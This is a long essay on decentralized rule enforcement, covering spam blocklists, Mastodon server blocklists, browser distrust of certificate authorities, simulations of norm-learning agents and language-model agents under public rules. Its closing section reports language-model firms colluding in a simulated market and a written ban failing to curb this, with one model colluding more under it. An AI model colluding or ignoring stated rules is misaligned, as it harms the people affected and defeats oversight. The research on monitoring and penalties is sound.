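Popular lists had tens of thousands of users in 2012, and many server owners didn't check whether a list still worked after setting up their servers to use it. Operators who wanted to shut down a list had a problem because servers kept sending them queries. Some operators removed every entry, which let all the spam through. Others listed the entire Internet to force server owners to notice, and any server that rejected mail based on that list then rejected all mail.

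The same thing can happen by accident. Levine describes a list whose operator abandoned its domain name. Someone else registered the name and pointed every possible lookup at a website, so mail servers that treated any reply as a listing would have rejected mail from every sender.

A simple test can detect these failures. A working list always includes the dummy address 127.0.0.2 and never includes 127.0.0.1. If the first is missing, the list has stopped working, and if the second is present, the list probably includes every address. Lewis and Sergeant also ask operators to give at least a month's warning before closing a list and to keep its domain name registered indefinitely.

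A mail server applies a blocklist's rulings without its owner having to think about them. Enforcement therefore takes little effort, but owners may go on enforcing a list long after they would have stopped trusting it. The oil buyers, by contrast, would have noticed if the elders had condemned every trader in town, because each of them would have had to go without oil.

### Mastodon servers and their competing lists

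Email users broadly agree that spam is a nuisance. Blocklists are harder to make work on Mastodon, free software that lets people run their own social media servers. Users on different servers can follow one another, but a server's owner can't delete posts or close accounts on somebody else's server. The owner can complain to the other server's owner, or block either an individual user or the whole server.

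*The Effects of Group Sanctions on Participation and Toxicity* (2024) uses data on 7,445 blocks between servers on Mastodon and a related network. A block on Mastodon cuts the follower connections between the two servers in both directions. It punishes everyone on the blocked server for what some of them did, and users on the blocking server lose contacts too. A block like this therefore resembles a month without oil more than rejecting spam does.

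*Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,807 Mastodon servers with at least ten active users. Only 364 published the list of servers they blocked, and 169 of those gave reasons. Of these, 70% cited spam, 50% harassment, and 24% a connection with Facebook or its parent company, Meta. Newcomers would have had trouble working out from the published lists and reasons which conduct was likely to get them blocked.

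Several groups publish shared lists to save server owners work, but they choose entries differently. Seirdy's Tier-0 list includes a server if at least 15 of 27 source lists do, but it doesn't name those sources. FediNuke takes the worst offenders from Tier-0. IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports volunteer moderators, has one list that it reviews by hand and another, CARIAD, that mainly reflects what large servers block.

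Zhang and colleagues interviewed eleven people who run or moderate Mastodon servers and one experienced writer on the network. Some preferred to block too much, because a mistake causes only some temporary loss of contact. Others didn't want to apply a stranger's moral judgment to a whole community. One participant objected that CARIAD reflects the priorities of large servers and won't protect many minorities. On its page for the list, IFTAS acknowledges a bias towards white and global north views. In the model's terms, convergence is low for some owners, and they have good reason to look for another classifier or do without one.

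Gehl, a media scholar at York University in Toronto, also points out that lists don't include their selection criteria, so an owner who imports one can see which servers are on it but may not see why each was added. Threads, Meta's social network, appeared on CARIAD because many large servers blocked it. IFTAS warned owners who wanted to stay connected to Threads to make an exception before importing the list.

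### What happens when the lists disagree

In 2026 IFTAS split CARIAD into three files, containing servers blocked by at least 51%, 66% and 80% of the servers it observes. Suppose 60% of the observed servers block one that tolerates harassment. Owners who use the 51% file will block it, while those who use the 66% or 80% file won't, although they all trust IFTAS. This disagreement weakens deterrence, because the harassers keep part of their audience and their server's owner has less reason to stop them. But each server that blocks them still protects its own users, whereas a boycott by one buyer in the two-buyer oil market achieved nothing.

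Disagreement also makes it harder for a blocked server to recover. IFTAS offers free appeals and typically processes requests about CARIAD within three business days, but its decision doesn't bind other lists or owners who copied an entry by hand, and no body has the authority to clear a server everywhere. Suppose a server has solved its problem and has an 80% chance of persuading each of five lists to remove it. If the decisions are independent, the chance that all five remove it is about one in three. Among the Maghribi traders, Abūn ben Sadaqa similarly struggled to find associates even after he cleared his name.

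Lists that count other servers' blocks can also exaggerate how much servers agree. Suppose 11 of 20 observed servers block a newcomer, which puts it in the 51% file. If four of the remaining nine import that file automatically, 15 of the 20 now block the newcomer, and it enters the 66% file without anyone reviewing it again. If four of the original 11 then removed their blocks, the newcomer would still have 11 blocks and stay in the 51% file, although only seven of those blocks came from moderators who had judged it themselves. IFTAS reviews new entries, which may catch some of these cases.

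### Mastodon lists in 2025 and 2026

Hadfield and Weingast assume that consulting the classifier is free and don't ask who pays for it. IFTAS ran out of money in 2025. Fediverse Report, a newsletter about these networks, reported that IFTAS was closing most of its services, including one that supplied shared lists to servers. IFTAS kept publishing lists, but its *Deprecation notice CARIAD Domain Observatory transition* (2026) told owners in July that the web service behind CARIAD was broken and that they should stop using it immediately. The three files replaced it.

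Mastodon's developers are making shared blocklists easier to use. Mastodon's *Sovereign Tech Agency funding* (2026) announced €614,000 for several projects, including one that lets server owners subscribe to other people's blocklists and either apply them automatically or treat them as suggestions. According to Releasebot's *Mastodon Release Notes* (2026), a test version released on 4 November included list synchronization as an experimental feature, and the developers expected to turn it on for all servers in the next release.

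Automatic subscriptions would make blocking on Mastodon nearly as easy as rejecting spam. Server owners might then settle on a few lists, especially since some server software already offers the IFTAS list of high-risk servers as a default option. That would make it harder for offenders to keep an audience, but also for servers listed by mistake.

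## Web certificates and the browsers that withdraw trust

A certificate authority is an organization that checks who controls a website and signs a certificate to confirm it. Browser makers decide which authorities to recognize, and hardly any users choose their own, whereas the owner of a mail server picks its blocklists. An authority that browser makers stop recognizing usually loses its business.

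Suppose Ruth opens bank.example. The site sends her browser a certificate, a file that ties that name to a cryptographic key. The browser uses the key to confirm that it has reached the bank before sending anything private. An impostor who intercepts her traffic can send a different key, but needs a certificate authority's signature to make the browser accept it as the bank's.

Authorities sign most certificates indirectly, using a closely guarded master key, called a root, to approve intermediate keys that then sign the websites' certificates. Ruth's browser follows the signatures back to the root and looks for it in a root store, the list of roots that the browser's maker has approved. The page opens if the root is on the list; otherwise, she may see a warning or an error page, as Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains for Google's Chrome browser.

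Browsers trust roughly a hundred certificate authorities, according to *How eMudhra, India's biggest digital certificate firm, became part of the internet's trust list* (MK, 2026). Almost any of them can issue a certificate for any website, so a careless authority in one country endangers a foreign bank that has never dealt with it.

Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla (the maker of Firefox) each run a root program that decides which certificate authorities to admit. The programs require authorities to follow the Baseline Requirements, which authorities and browser makers write together in the CA/Browser Forum. Each program also adds its own rules.

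An authority can revoke a single certificate before it expires, which affects one website. A browser maker can stop trusting a whole authority, which affects every website that uses it. Revocation often isn't a punishment for the website, because authorities must also revoke certificates they issued incorrectly.

### DigiNotar and the public logs

In July 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued hundreds of false certificates, including one for Google's websites. Somebody used the Google certificate to intercept connections from about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran. DigiNotar knew about the break-in by mid-July but didn't tell the browser makers. They found out in late August, after an Iranian user asked about a warning in Chrome, which had a built-in list of the authorities allowed to vouch for Google. The browser makers stopped trusting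 DigiNotar within days, and it went bankrupt in September. The Dutch government used DigiNotar for its own websites, so Microsoft delayed its ban in the Netherlands by a week at the government's request.

Most websites had no such protection, and their owners couldn't know which certificates a hundred authorities were signing for their sites. Google engineers designed Certificate Transparency so that they could find out. An authority sends each new certificate to several public logs, and each log returns a signed and dated receipt. Browsers that enforce the system reject a certificate that comes without enough receipts. Each log also publishes short mathematical summaries of its contents. The summaries stop matching if the log's operator deletes or alters an entry. Chrome has required the receipts for new certificates since 2018, and Firefox since 2025.

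A public certificate log doesn't stop an authority from signing a false certificate. A bank has to watch the logs for certificates issued in its name, and often only the bank can tell that it never asked for one. But anyone can search the logs for certificates that break a technical rule, and everyone sees the same evidence.

### Why live checks failed

Authorities originally announced revocations by publishing signed lists of serial numbers for browsers to download, but the lists became too large for this. After a 2014 software flaw called Heartbleed led many websites to replace their keys, one authority's list grew from 22 kilobytes to nearly 5 megabytes.

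In a live check, the browser uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to query the authority about one certificate at a time. The authority's server returns a signed answer, but the request also reveals which website the user is visiting. If no answer arrives, because the server is down or a hotel's login page is blocking the connection, most browsers let the user through. An attacker who can intercept Ruth's connection to the bank can usually block the check too, so it does little to stop the people it was meant to catch.

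Browsers could have refused to connect whenever a live certificate check went unanswered, but they would have blocked many harmless connections. Suppose one check in 500 fails for innocent reasons, and one connection in a million involves a stolen certificate. A strict browser would block 2,000 harmless connections for each attack, and its users could switch to a less strict one. Google removed routine live checks from Chrome in 2012.

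Browser makers now collect revocations and send them to users' browsers in advance, so an attacker can't defeat the check by blocking one request during the attack. Chrome's list covers only selected revocations, while Mozilla's CRLite, which reached ordinary Firefox users in 2025, covers nearly all of them.

Mozilla's original design for CRLite compresses the list of revoked certificates with a chain of filters. A filter is a compact test that matches everything put into it but also wrongly matches a few other things. Suppose there are 10 million valid certificates and 100,000 revoked ones, and each filter wrongly matches one item in 100. The first filter holds the revoked certificates and wrongly matches 100,000 valid ones. Mozilla can identify these because the public logs list the certificates in use, and it puts them into a second filter. The second filter wrongly matches 1,000 of the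 revoked certificates, which go into a third, and so on until no errors remain. The browser tries the filters in order. A certificate that doesn't match the first is valid, one that matches only the first is revoked, one that matches only the first two is valid, and the answers keep alternating.

Many certificates are revoked for harmless reasons, such as a website replacing its certificate. Minutes of a March 2026 meeting of the CA/Browser Forum (2026) describe Mozilla's work on separating these revocations from cases such as stolen keys, which would give browsers a clearer signal of danger.

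Shorter lifetimes reduce the need for revocation. In April 2025 the Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. If a thief steals a key at a random moment and nobody notices, the certificate stays usable for 199 days on average under the old limit and about 24 under the 2029 limit. Let's Encrypt, the largest authority, shut down its live checking service in August 2025 and offers certificates that last about six days. Expiry works even if nobody learns of the theft, and it needs no separate decision to punish anyone.

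### How Entrust lost the browsers' trust

Entrust, an American company, was one of the oldest certificate authorities. In March 2024 Ryan Dickson, who works on Chrome's root program, pointed out that Entrust's extended validation certificates lacked a required link to its published practices. These certificates cost more because the authority also checks the legal identity of the website's owner. Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024) counts about 26,668 certificates with this fault.

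The rules gave Entrust five days to revoke the faulty certificates, but it kept issuing more. It argued that the requirements were ambiguous, that the link missing from the certificates didn't affect security, and that mass revocation would hurt its customers. It also proposed changing the rule. After other participants in Mozilla's public forum objected, Entrust agreed to stop issuing the certificates and to revoke the existing ones, but by 1 May it had revoked only 55%. In its public report, van Brouwershaven's *Entrust* (2024), the company acknowledges that it missed the deadline.

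A certificate authority has little reason to revoke certificates promptly, because doing so disrupts the customers who pay it. In an earlier case, Entrust named eight customers who had resisted quick revocation, some because they allowed no changes to their systems at the end of the year. The browser makers' threat to stop trusting an authority has to outweigh that pressure from customers.

In May, Mozilla wrote that the incidents had been relatively minor at first but that Entrust's poor response had made them much worse, and asked for a full report by 7 June. On 27 June, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet promises to improve. Entrust's chief executive told customers that the events had had "no security implications", according to Red Sift's *Google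 will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*.

The chief executive may have been right about the missing link, but browsers still had to decide whether to trust Entrust. If an authority takes months to replace certificates when nothing is at stake, users have reason to doubt that it would replace them within days after a theft. Mozilla reached its own decision on 31 July. In *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, Wilson (2024) explained that Entrust's new commitments hardly differed from those it had made in 2020 and then broken.

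Both browser makers continued to trust certificates issued up to a cut-off date, which was 11 November 2024 for Chrome and 30 November for Firefox. Apple chose 15 November, according to DigiCert, a rival certificate authority. A website with an older certificate could use it until it expired, up to 398 days later, so Entrust's customers had time to switch and visitors would see few warnings. This made the sanction much easier to impose, because most of the loss fell on Entrust. Companies could also set their own copies of Chrome to keep trusting Entrust.

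The cut-off worked less well outside browsers. Many other programs copy Mozilla's list of roots, but most of them use a format that can't record a cut-off date. Ayer (2024), in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, found that most would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, while some would reject even the old ones that Mozilla had meant to protect. Ayer also pointed out that Mozilla relied on the issue date written in the certificate, which an authority can falsify. Chrome used the date on the log's receipt, which an authority can't backdate without a log's help.

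Entrust kept some of its customers for a while by vetting applicants while another authority, SSL.com, issued the certificates. In January 2025, Entrust announced the sale of its public certificate business to Sectigo (Entrust, 2025). Entrust stopped issuing website certificates from its own roots that March. By September, Sectigo had moved more than half a million certificates to its own system (Sectigo, 2025).

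### Authorities with many customers

Symantec was harder to drop because it had issued about 30% of valid certificates in 2015. In January 2017 Ayer found certificates in the public logs that Symantec should not have issued. Symantec counted 127 bad certificates, while Google questioned at least 30,000 that Symantec's partners had issued without proper supervision. Chrome withdrew trust in two stages, in April and October 2018, after Symantec had sold its certificate business to DigiCert. Mozilla postponed the last stage of its own withdrawal because more than 1% of the million most popular websites still used the old certificates, and Firefox would have shown warnings on all of them.

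Withdrawing trust can also be harder when governments use the certificates. In 2025 Chrome stopped trusting new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2025) gave about two months' notice. Mozilla had separately planned to retire an old Chunghwa root, but in *Postponement of Removal of Websites Trust Bit for ePKI Root CA* it considered a delay while Taiwan's digital ministry arranged about 12,000 new certificates for government websites.

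Browser makers act much faster when users are in danger. On 17 October 2026, a researcher called Wayne proved that anyone could work out the private keys of eight intermediates belonging to eMudhra, an Indian authority. With one of those keys, an attacker could impersonate any website to software that trusted the intermediate. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026) records that Chrome and Firefox blocked the intermediates the same day, Apple two days later and Microsoft the day after that. More than twenty other software projects had to prepare their own updates.

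The weak keys had been recoverable from public certificates since April 2025, so publication alone didn't ensure that anybody noticed. But the logs contained no website certificates signed with those keys, which indicated that nobody had used them against browsers that require logging. The logs couldn't rule out their use against software that doesn't. Logs also show little about how an authority runs its equipment. From July 2027, Mozilla's *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) will require authorities to obtain auditors' reports that describe their controls and how the auditors tested them.

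On 22 October eMudhra (2026) announced that it was leaving the global website certificate business. Chrome had already removed one of eMudhra's roots, and in November Chrome stopped trusting new certificates under the other. The Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) explained that eMudhra hadn't convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the eight known keys. The burden of proof was therefore on eMudhra, whereas an ordinary court would put it on the accuser.

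eMudhra first estimated that its customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026). Firefox users reported that two Indian government websites wouldn't load. Indian officials called the overall effect limited and temporary, as IANS reported in *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident* (2026).

### Is this decentralized enforcement?

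Hundreds of millions of browsers refuse the connections, but four companies make nearly all the decisions, and the browsers' owners seldom make any. Users can change the settings or switch browsers, though on an iPhone even Chrome has to use Apple's list of trusted certificate authorities. *Entrust situation* (Rowley and Trzupek) puts Chrome's market share at about 65% in 2024.

One large browser maker is enough to drive a certificate authority out of the market. An online shop won't keep a certificate that loses it 65% of its visitors, or even 10%, when it can get another for free. The equivalent in the oil market would be a few customers so large that the trader couldn't do without any of them. Browser makers don't need to coordinate, so their success is little evidence about whether thousands of small enforcers could coordinate.

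The ability to withdraw trust also gives each browser maker power over the rules. In 2019 most certificate authorities voted against a proposal in the CA/Browser Forum to limit certificates to about a year. Apple announced in 2020 that its browser would reject new certificates lasting longer than 398 days, and authorities had to comply because no website wanted a certificate that failed on iPhones. Google decided in 2025 that an authority couldn't use a root in Chrome's store for anything except authenticating websites, as Ristić describes in *Web PKI Ditches TLS Client Authentication*. From September 2027, according to DigiCert, Chrome will accept only two active roots from each authority.

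Browser makers also judge whether certificate authorities have broken the rules. In August 2026 Google told SECOM, a Japanese authority, that it had broken a notification rule in Chrome's policy and asked it to file a public incident report. Google keeps an authority if its value to Chrome's users exceeds the risk, a test whose outcome is hard to predict. Google also runs its own certificate authority, so it judges its competitors, and it was one of the victims in the DigiNotar case. Under Hadfield and Weingast's model, the classifier should have no stake in the result. Google's interests don't show that its decisions were wrong, however, and Mozilla reached the same conclusion about Entrust.

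In other respects the root programs have many of the legal attributes. They publish their rules and reasons, and certificate authorities answer criticism in public. Mozilla consults the public before changing its policy and allows appeals within the organization. However, Mozilla's *CA/Maintenance and Enforcement* describes its list of likely responses to each kind of failure as non-binding and enforcement as "not intended to be punitive".

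This openness is a puzzle for Hadfield and Weingast, who expect it mainly where a classifier needs other people to enforce its rulings. Browser makers could stop trusting an authority without explaining why. They may be open because they depend on outsiders such as Ayer and Wayne to find faults, and because website owners are more likely to tolerate a disruption they understand. If so, a body can have good reasons to hold public hearings even when it does all the punishing itself.

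Governments can limit the browser makers' power through regulation. A 2024 European Union regulation requires browsers to recognize certain certificates from authorities that national governments supervise. Mozilla campaigned against an earlier draft because it feared having to keep trusting authorities it considered unsafe. The final text lets browser makers take precautions when they have substantiated security concerns, but they must then notify regulators, who can order them to restore recognition.

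## Simulated learning agents with a public marker of forbidden acts

Researchers can run the same simulation with and without a public classifier and compare the results, which they can't do with a historical case such as medieval Iceland and its Lawspeaker. Several overlapping teams, many including Hadfield, built simulations of rule enforcement between 2018 and 2024. Most of their agents were far simpler than the language models of 2026.

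Most of these experiments use multi-agent reinforcement learning. Each agent has its own neural network, which takes in a picture of the nearby squares and chooses an action, such as stepping forward or turning left. At first the agent acts at random. The training procedure then adjusts the network so that, in similar situations, actions that gained points become more likely and actions that lost points become less likely. Several agents learn at once in the same world, so each has to adapt to others whose behavior is also changing. In these experiments an agent can also fire a beam, or "zap", that penalizes another agent, though nobody tells the agents what a rule or a punishment is.

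### Why a group might enforce pointless rules

The earliest study used agents that update their beliefs by a fixed formula, not reinforcement learners. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018) asked why groups enforce so many rules that do not directly affect anyone's welfare. They call these "silly rules", although people may care deeply about them. For example, Awá men in Brazil make arrows with dark feathers, and villagers mock the one man who uses bright feathers and makes his arrows much longer.

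They argue that silly rules give people evidence about whether their neighbours still punish, with little loss to anyone. Suppose the oil town bans selling on holy days. If Ruth sees Omar turn away a trader who broke the ban, she learns that he probably still follows the elders, without anyone having to lose oil.

The simulated groups had 100 members. In each interaction, one member was a potential victim and another was a bystander. An outsider broke the rule unless the bystander was a punisher. If the rule was important, the victim gained 1 when the bystander was a punisher and lost 1 otherwise. If the rule was silly, the victim neither gained nor lost. Membership was therefore worthwhile only if more than half the members were punishers. Members estimated the share of punishers from what they saw and left permanently if staying no longer seemed worthwhile.

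In a stable group, 60% of members were punishers, and each member began as if it had already seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers. Meeting one non-punisher would lower its estimate of the share of punishers only from 60% to 59%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues then made members less confident by replacing the 30 and 20 with 1.2 and 0.8. Meeting one non-punisher now lowered the estimate to 40%, so a few chance meetings with non-punishers could lead members to leave a good group.

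Silly rules helped because members could correct their estimates of how many others were punishers before much was at stake. When nine in ten interactions involved silly rules and punishers lost little by punishing, about 75% of the disrupted groups survived for 250 rounds, with an average of 50 members. Groups with fewer silly rules did worse. When only 40% of members really were punishers, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for members because they no longer benefited from belonging.

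Silly rules also had a drawback, because punishers gave up a little reward in every interaction to signal that they would punish. In groups that were already confident, these signals provided no useful information, and the groups collapsed more often if the loss of reward was large. The simulation also fixes which members are punishers and assumes that everyone knows the rules, so it shows how members can find out whether a rule system still works, but not why anyone would punish.

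### Learning to punish before learning to comply

Silly rules can also give agents practice at following and enforcing rules. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) trained populations of 12 agents, eight of which played at a time in a field of coloured berries. Each berry was worth 4 points, but an agent that ate a poisonous pink one got only 1 point per berry once the poison took effect 100 steps later. By then it had usually eaten many other berries, so it was very hard to learn which one had caused the harm.

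An agent lost 20 points when it fired its beam, and an agent hit by the beam lost 35. One version of the world had no taboos. In a second, pink berries were taboo. An agent that ate one changed colour in the view of the others, and any agent that then hit it with the beam gained a net 15 points. A third version added an identical taboo on a harmless berry. The researchers trained 15 populations with one taboo and 15 with two.

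Agents without taboos never learned to avoid the poison, but agents with the pink-berry taboo did, and their groups eventually earned more, even after subtracting the cost of punishment. The extra taboo made them learn faster and temporarily raised the group's earnings further. Köster and colleagues divided the training into ten periods and found a significant advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the result for the sixth is not significant after correcting for ten comparisons.

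The agents first stopped zapping others that had broken no taboo, then got better at hitting those that had, and only then learned to avoid the taboo berries. They had little reason to avoid the berries until others reliably punished eating them. A second taboo gave agents more offenders to practise on, and chasing and hitting an offender takes the same skill whichever berry it ate. When the researchers put trained agents alone in an empty room with one marked player, those from the two-taboo worlds punished it more readily. Boycotts may not benefit in the same way, because refusing to buy oil takes no such skill.

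The colour change took the place of a classification institution. Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged in an earlier version of the study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), that the environment supplied the classification, and they compared this to Iceland's Lawspeaker. But the Lawspeaker only stated the law, and Icelanders still had to find out who had broken it, whereas the berry world marked every offender immediately and without error.

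### Learning the group's rules from its punishments

Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues (2021), in *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions*, removed this ready-made label. Their agents used the Classifier Norm Model, which adds a second network to predict whether the group would punish what the agent is looking at. This classifier learns from a public record of every time one agent was close enough to zap another, including what the first agent saw and whether it zapped. An agent gets a bonus for zapping when its classifier predicts the group's disapproval and is penalized for zapping when it doesn't.

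Vinitsky and colleagues tested the design in a game called Allelopathic Harvest, in which agents plant and eat berries of three colours. Each colour ripens faster the more of the field it covers, so a group does best by planting only one colour. Half the agents get double points for red berries and half for green. Planting earns nothing, so each agent also gains by leaving the planting to others.

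Over 20 runs, groups with the classifier came closer to planting a single colour and earned more on average than groups without it. Small accidents early in training grew into rules. If agents happened to zap those that had planted red, their classifiers learned to predict that red planters would be zapped, and the bonus led agents to zap them. Some groups ended up planting blue, which gave none of the agents double points. These groups had developed a custom but had no body like the elders to announce that everyone should switch to red.

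Customs learned this way could also fade. In another game, about cleaning up pollution, the gains shrank unless the researchers stopped training the classifiers partway through. One explanation they suggest is that once agents stop committing an offence, the classifiers get no new examples of it and stop classifying it as punishable. A rule on the market gate would remain after years without an offence, which may be an advantage of institutions over custom. Agents also did better learning from the full public record than from only the punishments they saw themselves.

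### An altar at the centre of the field

*Altared Environments* (2024) tested a visible classification institution in a modified version of the same berry game. Eight of the 16 agents got double points for red berries, and the other eight for green ones. A three-by-three altar in the middle of the map showed a red berry, the approved colour. An agent that stepped onto the altar kept the picture in its memory. Each agent took on the colour of the berry it had last planted and could turn grey after eating, which helped others spot free riders.

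The experimenters compared three versions of the world. In all three, an agent hit by the beam lost 10 points, but the effect on the agent that fired it varied between versions.

| Version | Visible rule | Points for zapping a red agent | Points for zapping any other agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Free sanctioning** | None | 0 | 0 |
| **Hidden rule** | None | −10 | +10 |
| **Altar** | Red berry on the altar | −10 | +10 |

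With free sanctioning, the agents never settled on a colour. In the other two versions, red came to cover more than 95% of the field, but groups with the altar reached that level sooner and earned more throughout training. They also had fewer free riders. Agents in the hidden-rule world gradually stopped punishing, while those with the altar punished offenders more and more often.

This is weaker support for public classification than it seems, because the altar showed red throughout training and so added no information about which colour to enforce. An agent could learn from the points alone to zap everyone who wasn't red, as agents in the hidden-rule world did. The experimenters conjecture that the altar helped agents connect the rule with the points for punishing. But they report only curves, without the number of runs or any significance tests, so chance could explain some of the difference.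 The earnings curves also leave out what agents gained or lost by punishing others.

A more informative experiment would change the forbidden colour and measure how quickly the agents switched. Agents with an altar could read the new colour from it, while those in the hidden-rule world would have to discover it by trial and error. The experimenters propose studying changing rules and several conflicting altars in later work.

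### Institutions as traffic lights

*Normative Modules* (Sarkar, Blair and colleagues, 2024) defines a classification institution through correlated equilibrium, for which it cites the game theorist Robert Aumann. A traffic light is a standard example. Two drivers approach a junction from different roads. A driver who crosses while the other waits gains 1, a driver who waits gets 0, and if both cross, they crash and each loses 10.

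Without a traffic light, there is one equilibrium in which each driver goes with a probability of one in 11. Both usually wait, they crash on average once in 121 meetings, and each has an average payoff of 0. Suppose a light now shows green to one driver and red to the other, with equal chances. A driver who sees red expects the other to go, so the payoff is 0 for waiting and −10 for going. A driver who sees green expects the other to wait, so the payoff is 0 for waiting and 1 for going. Neither driver gains by disobeying the light, and each has an average payoff of 0.5.

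In a correlated equilibrium, a shared signal recommends an action to each player, and no player can do better by ignoring the recommendation if the others follow theirs. The elders' coin toss over the strip of land was another example, provided each neighbour expected the other to obey it.

Sarkar and colleagues apply this to a game in which each agent chooses a rule for deciding whom to sanction. The institution implements a correlated equilibrium if, when everyone else follows its classification, an agent does better on average by following it too than by using any other rule, including the agent's private judgment. If offenders also lose more from the resulting sanctions than they gain from the offence, the sanctions deter it.

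The elders' ruling differs from a traffic light because a driver who ignores a red light risks a crash, while Omar can ignore the ruling and get a month's oil. The ruling becomes a correlated equilibrium only if something offsets that gain, and the definition doesn't explain what would.

### Finding the chieftain whom the village follows

Hadfield and Weingast's model doesn't explain how buyers settle on one of several possible classifiers. Sarkar and colleagues studied the easier problem of how a newcomer finds out which classifier a community already follows. They placed a single learner based on the language model GPT-4 in a simulated village called Skymeadow, where the other villagers followed fixed programs. Villagers could harvest five kinds of fruit. At the start of each round, one or more chieftains announced which fruit everyone should pick, and villagers criticized those who broke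 the local rule.

The learner has an added normative module that predicts whether the community would criticize a possible action and whether each chieftain would. The module gives more weight to chieftains whose orders match the community's criticism. If two chieftains start with equal weight and each mistake halves a chieftain's weight, one who has made three mistakes counts for an eighth as much as one who has made none.

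In one experiment, the only chieftain ordered villagers to pick apples, and everybody else ignored the order. A learner with the module still picked some apples when there was only one other villager, but almost none when there were five. A learner without the module kept picking many apples despite the criticism. In a published transcript, villagers reject Chieftain Ophilia's order, saying that the elders valued a diverse harvest, but then nearly all pick bananas. The learner had to pay attention to what its neighbours did, because their stated reasons would have misled it.

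The other experiment had several chieftains, and the villagers all followed the same one. The learner with the module picked the right fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the learner without it often failed, especially in small villages. Sarkar and colleagues ran only three trials per setting. They acknowledge that they didn't explore the incentives to punish, and their programmed villagers could not choose to withhold criticism because it wasn't worth the effort.

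### Paying agents to punish

The reinforcement-learning experiments solve the incentive problem by rewarding agents for punishing others. A correct zap earned Köster and colleagues' agents nearly as much reward as four berries, and in the altar world it earned as much as five berries of an agent's favourite colour. Vinitsky and colleagues added a bonus for agreeing with the group. None of these agents needed Omar's motive for boycotting, which was to signal that the elders' rules still served him.

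Köster and colleagues intend the points to represent whatever rewards people get from punishing. Such rewards do exist. Icelandic prosecutors, for example, could claim part of an outlaw's property. But the simulation also checks every punishment and awards points only for correct ones. In a real market, somebody would have to fund such a bounty and verify the claims, which would reintroduce a small central enforcer.

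*Altared Environments* doesn't include a world with an altar but no reward for obeying it, which would be the most direct test of Hadfield and Weingast's theory. The free-sanctioning version removed both the reward and the rule, so either change could explain its failure. Agents in that version also lost nothing by punishing, so it doesn't show what they would do if punishing reduced their own reward.

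Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024) showed in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* that agents can learn rules without a reward for punishing. Their agents assume that everyone follows a shared set of rules and infer them from behaviour that seems to go against self-interest, such as leaving apples on another agent's land. These agents needed orders of magnitude less experience than agents that learn from sanctions, and the rules persisted as newcomers replaced experienced agents. However, each agent incurs an internal penalty for breaking a rule it believes in. This is closer to a conscience than to decentralized enforcement, and it would be risky to assume that agents built by strangers have one.

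### Work since 2024

As of June 2026, Hadfield listed two projects on classification institutions as in progress: "The Altar Project", with Rakshit Trivedi and others, and "Promises, partnerships and classification institutions", with Sarkar, Samir Reynolds and Wech Ring.

Hadfield's group has also tested whether newer language models can learn a community's rules when nobody announces them. In *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), a small language model tried to join two others that were discussing difficult exam questions. The two shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed a hidden rule, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". Otherwise they answered "No response." The newcomer had a strong reason to learn the rule, because the others' reasoning made its answers more accurate.

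A memory of the last ten discussions wasn't enough, even with a leading model. Adding a normative module helped considerably, though the results varied with the model and the kind of rule. Wynn and colleagues then gave individual members of the community habits that nobody enforced. The newcomer copied these too, and the versions that followed the real rule best tended to copy more of them. Children also copy pointless actions, but they do it less when copying has a downside.

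To test whether language models would do the same, the researchers limited answers to 200 words and introduced long-winded habits, such as opening with a sonnet. The newcomer failed to drop the sonnets and keep the rule. With the strongest module, its accuracy and rule-following both fell by more than half. No chieftain or altar made the rule public in these communities, so the newcomer had to distinguish it from its neighbours' habits by itself.

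## Language-model agents under public rules and sanctions

When Wynn and colleagues tested language models on a community's hidden rule, the newcomer had to work out the rule itself. Announcing a rule publicly removes that need, but an agent can still break a rule it knows. In most experiments that announce rules to language models, a program detects offences and imposes penalties, and the agents decide only whether to comply. In a few, agents can also report offenders or give something up to punish them, as Ruth and Omar did by going without oil.

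### A written ban and automatic fines

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, studied two simulated firms that could collude. A language model ran each firm and decided in every round how much of each of two products to make. A product's price fell as the firms' combined output of it rose. The firms couldn't talk to each other, but they often ended up dividing the market, with each concentrating on a different product.

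The researchers compared three versions of this market, running each one 90 times. In the first, the firms had no rules. In the second, each firm's instructions prohibited collusion and warned that somebody might be monitoring its decisions. In the third, a program checked for signs of collusion every round. It responded with a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of a round's profit, and in the worst cases a temporary ban from the market. Each firm could see its own standing and its rival's in public notices.

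| | No rules | Written ban | Public rules with automatic penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Runs with severe collusion** | 50% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| **Runs with strong or severe collusion** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |

The written ban did not reliably reduce collusion. Grok-4 Fast colluded less when its instructions included the ban, but GPT-5 Mini colluded more. The penalties worked much better, though the program had to act in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines.

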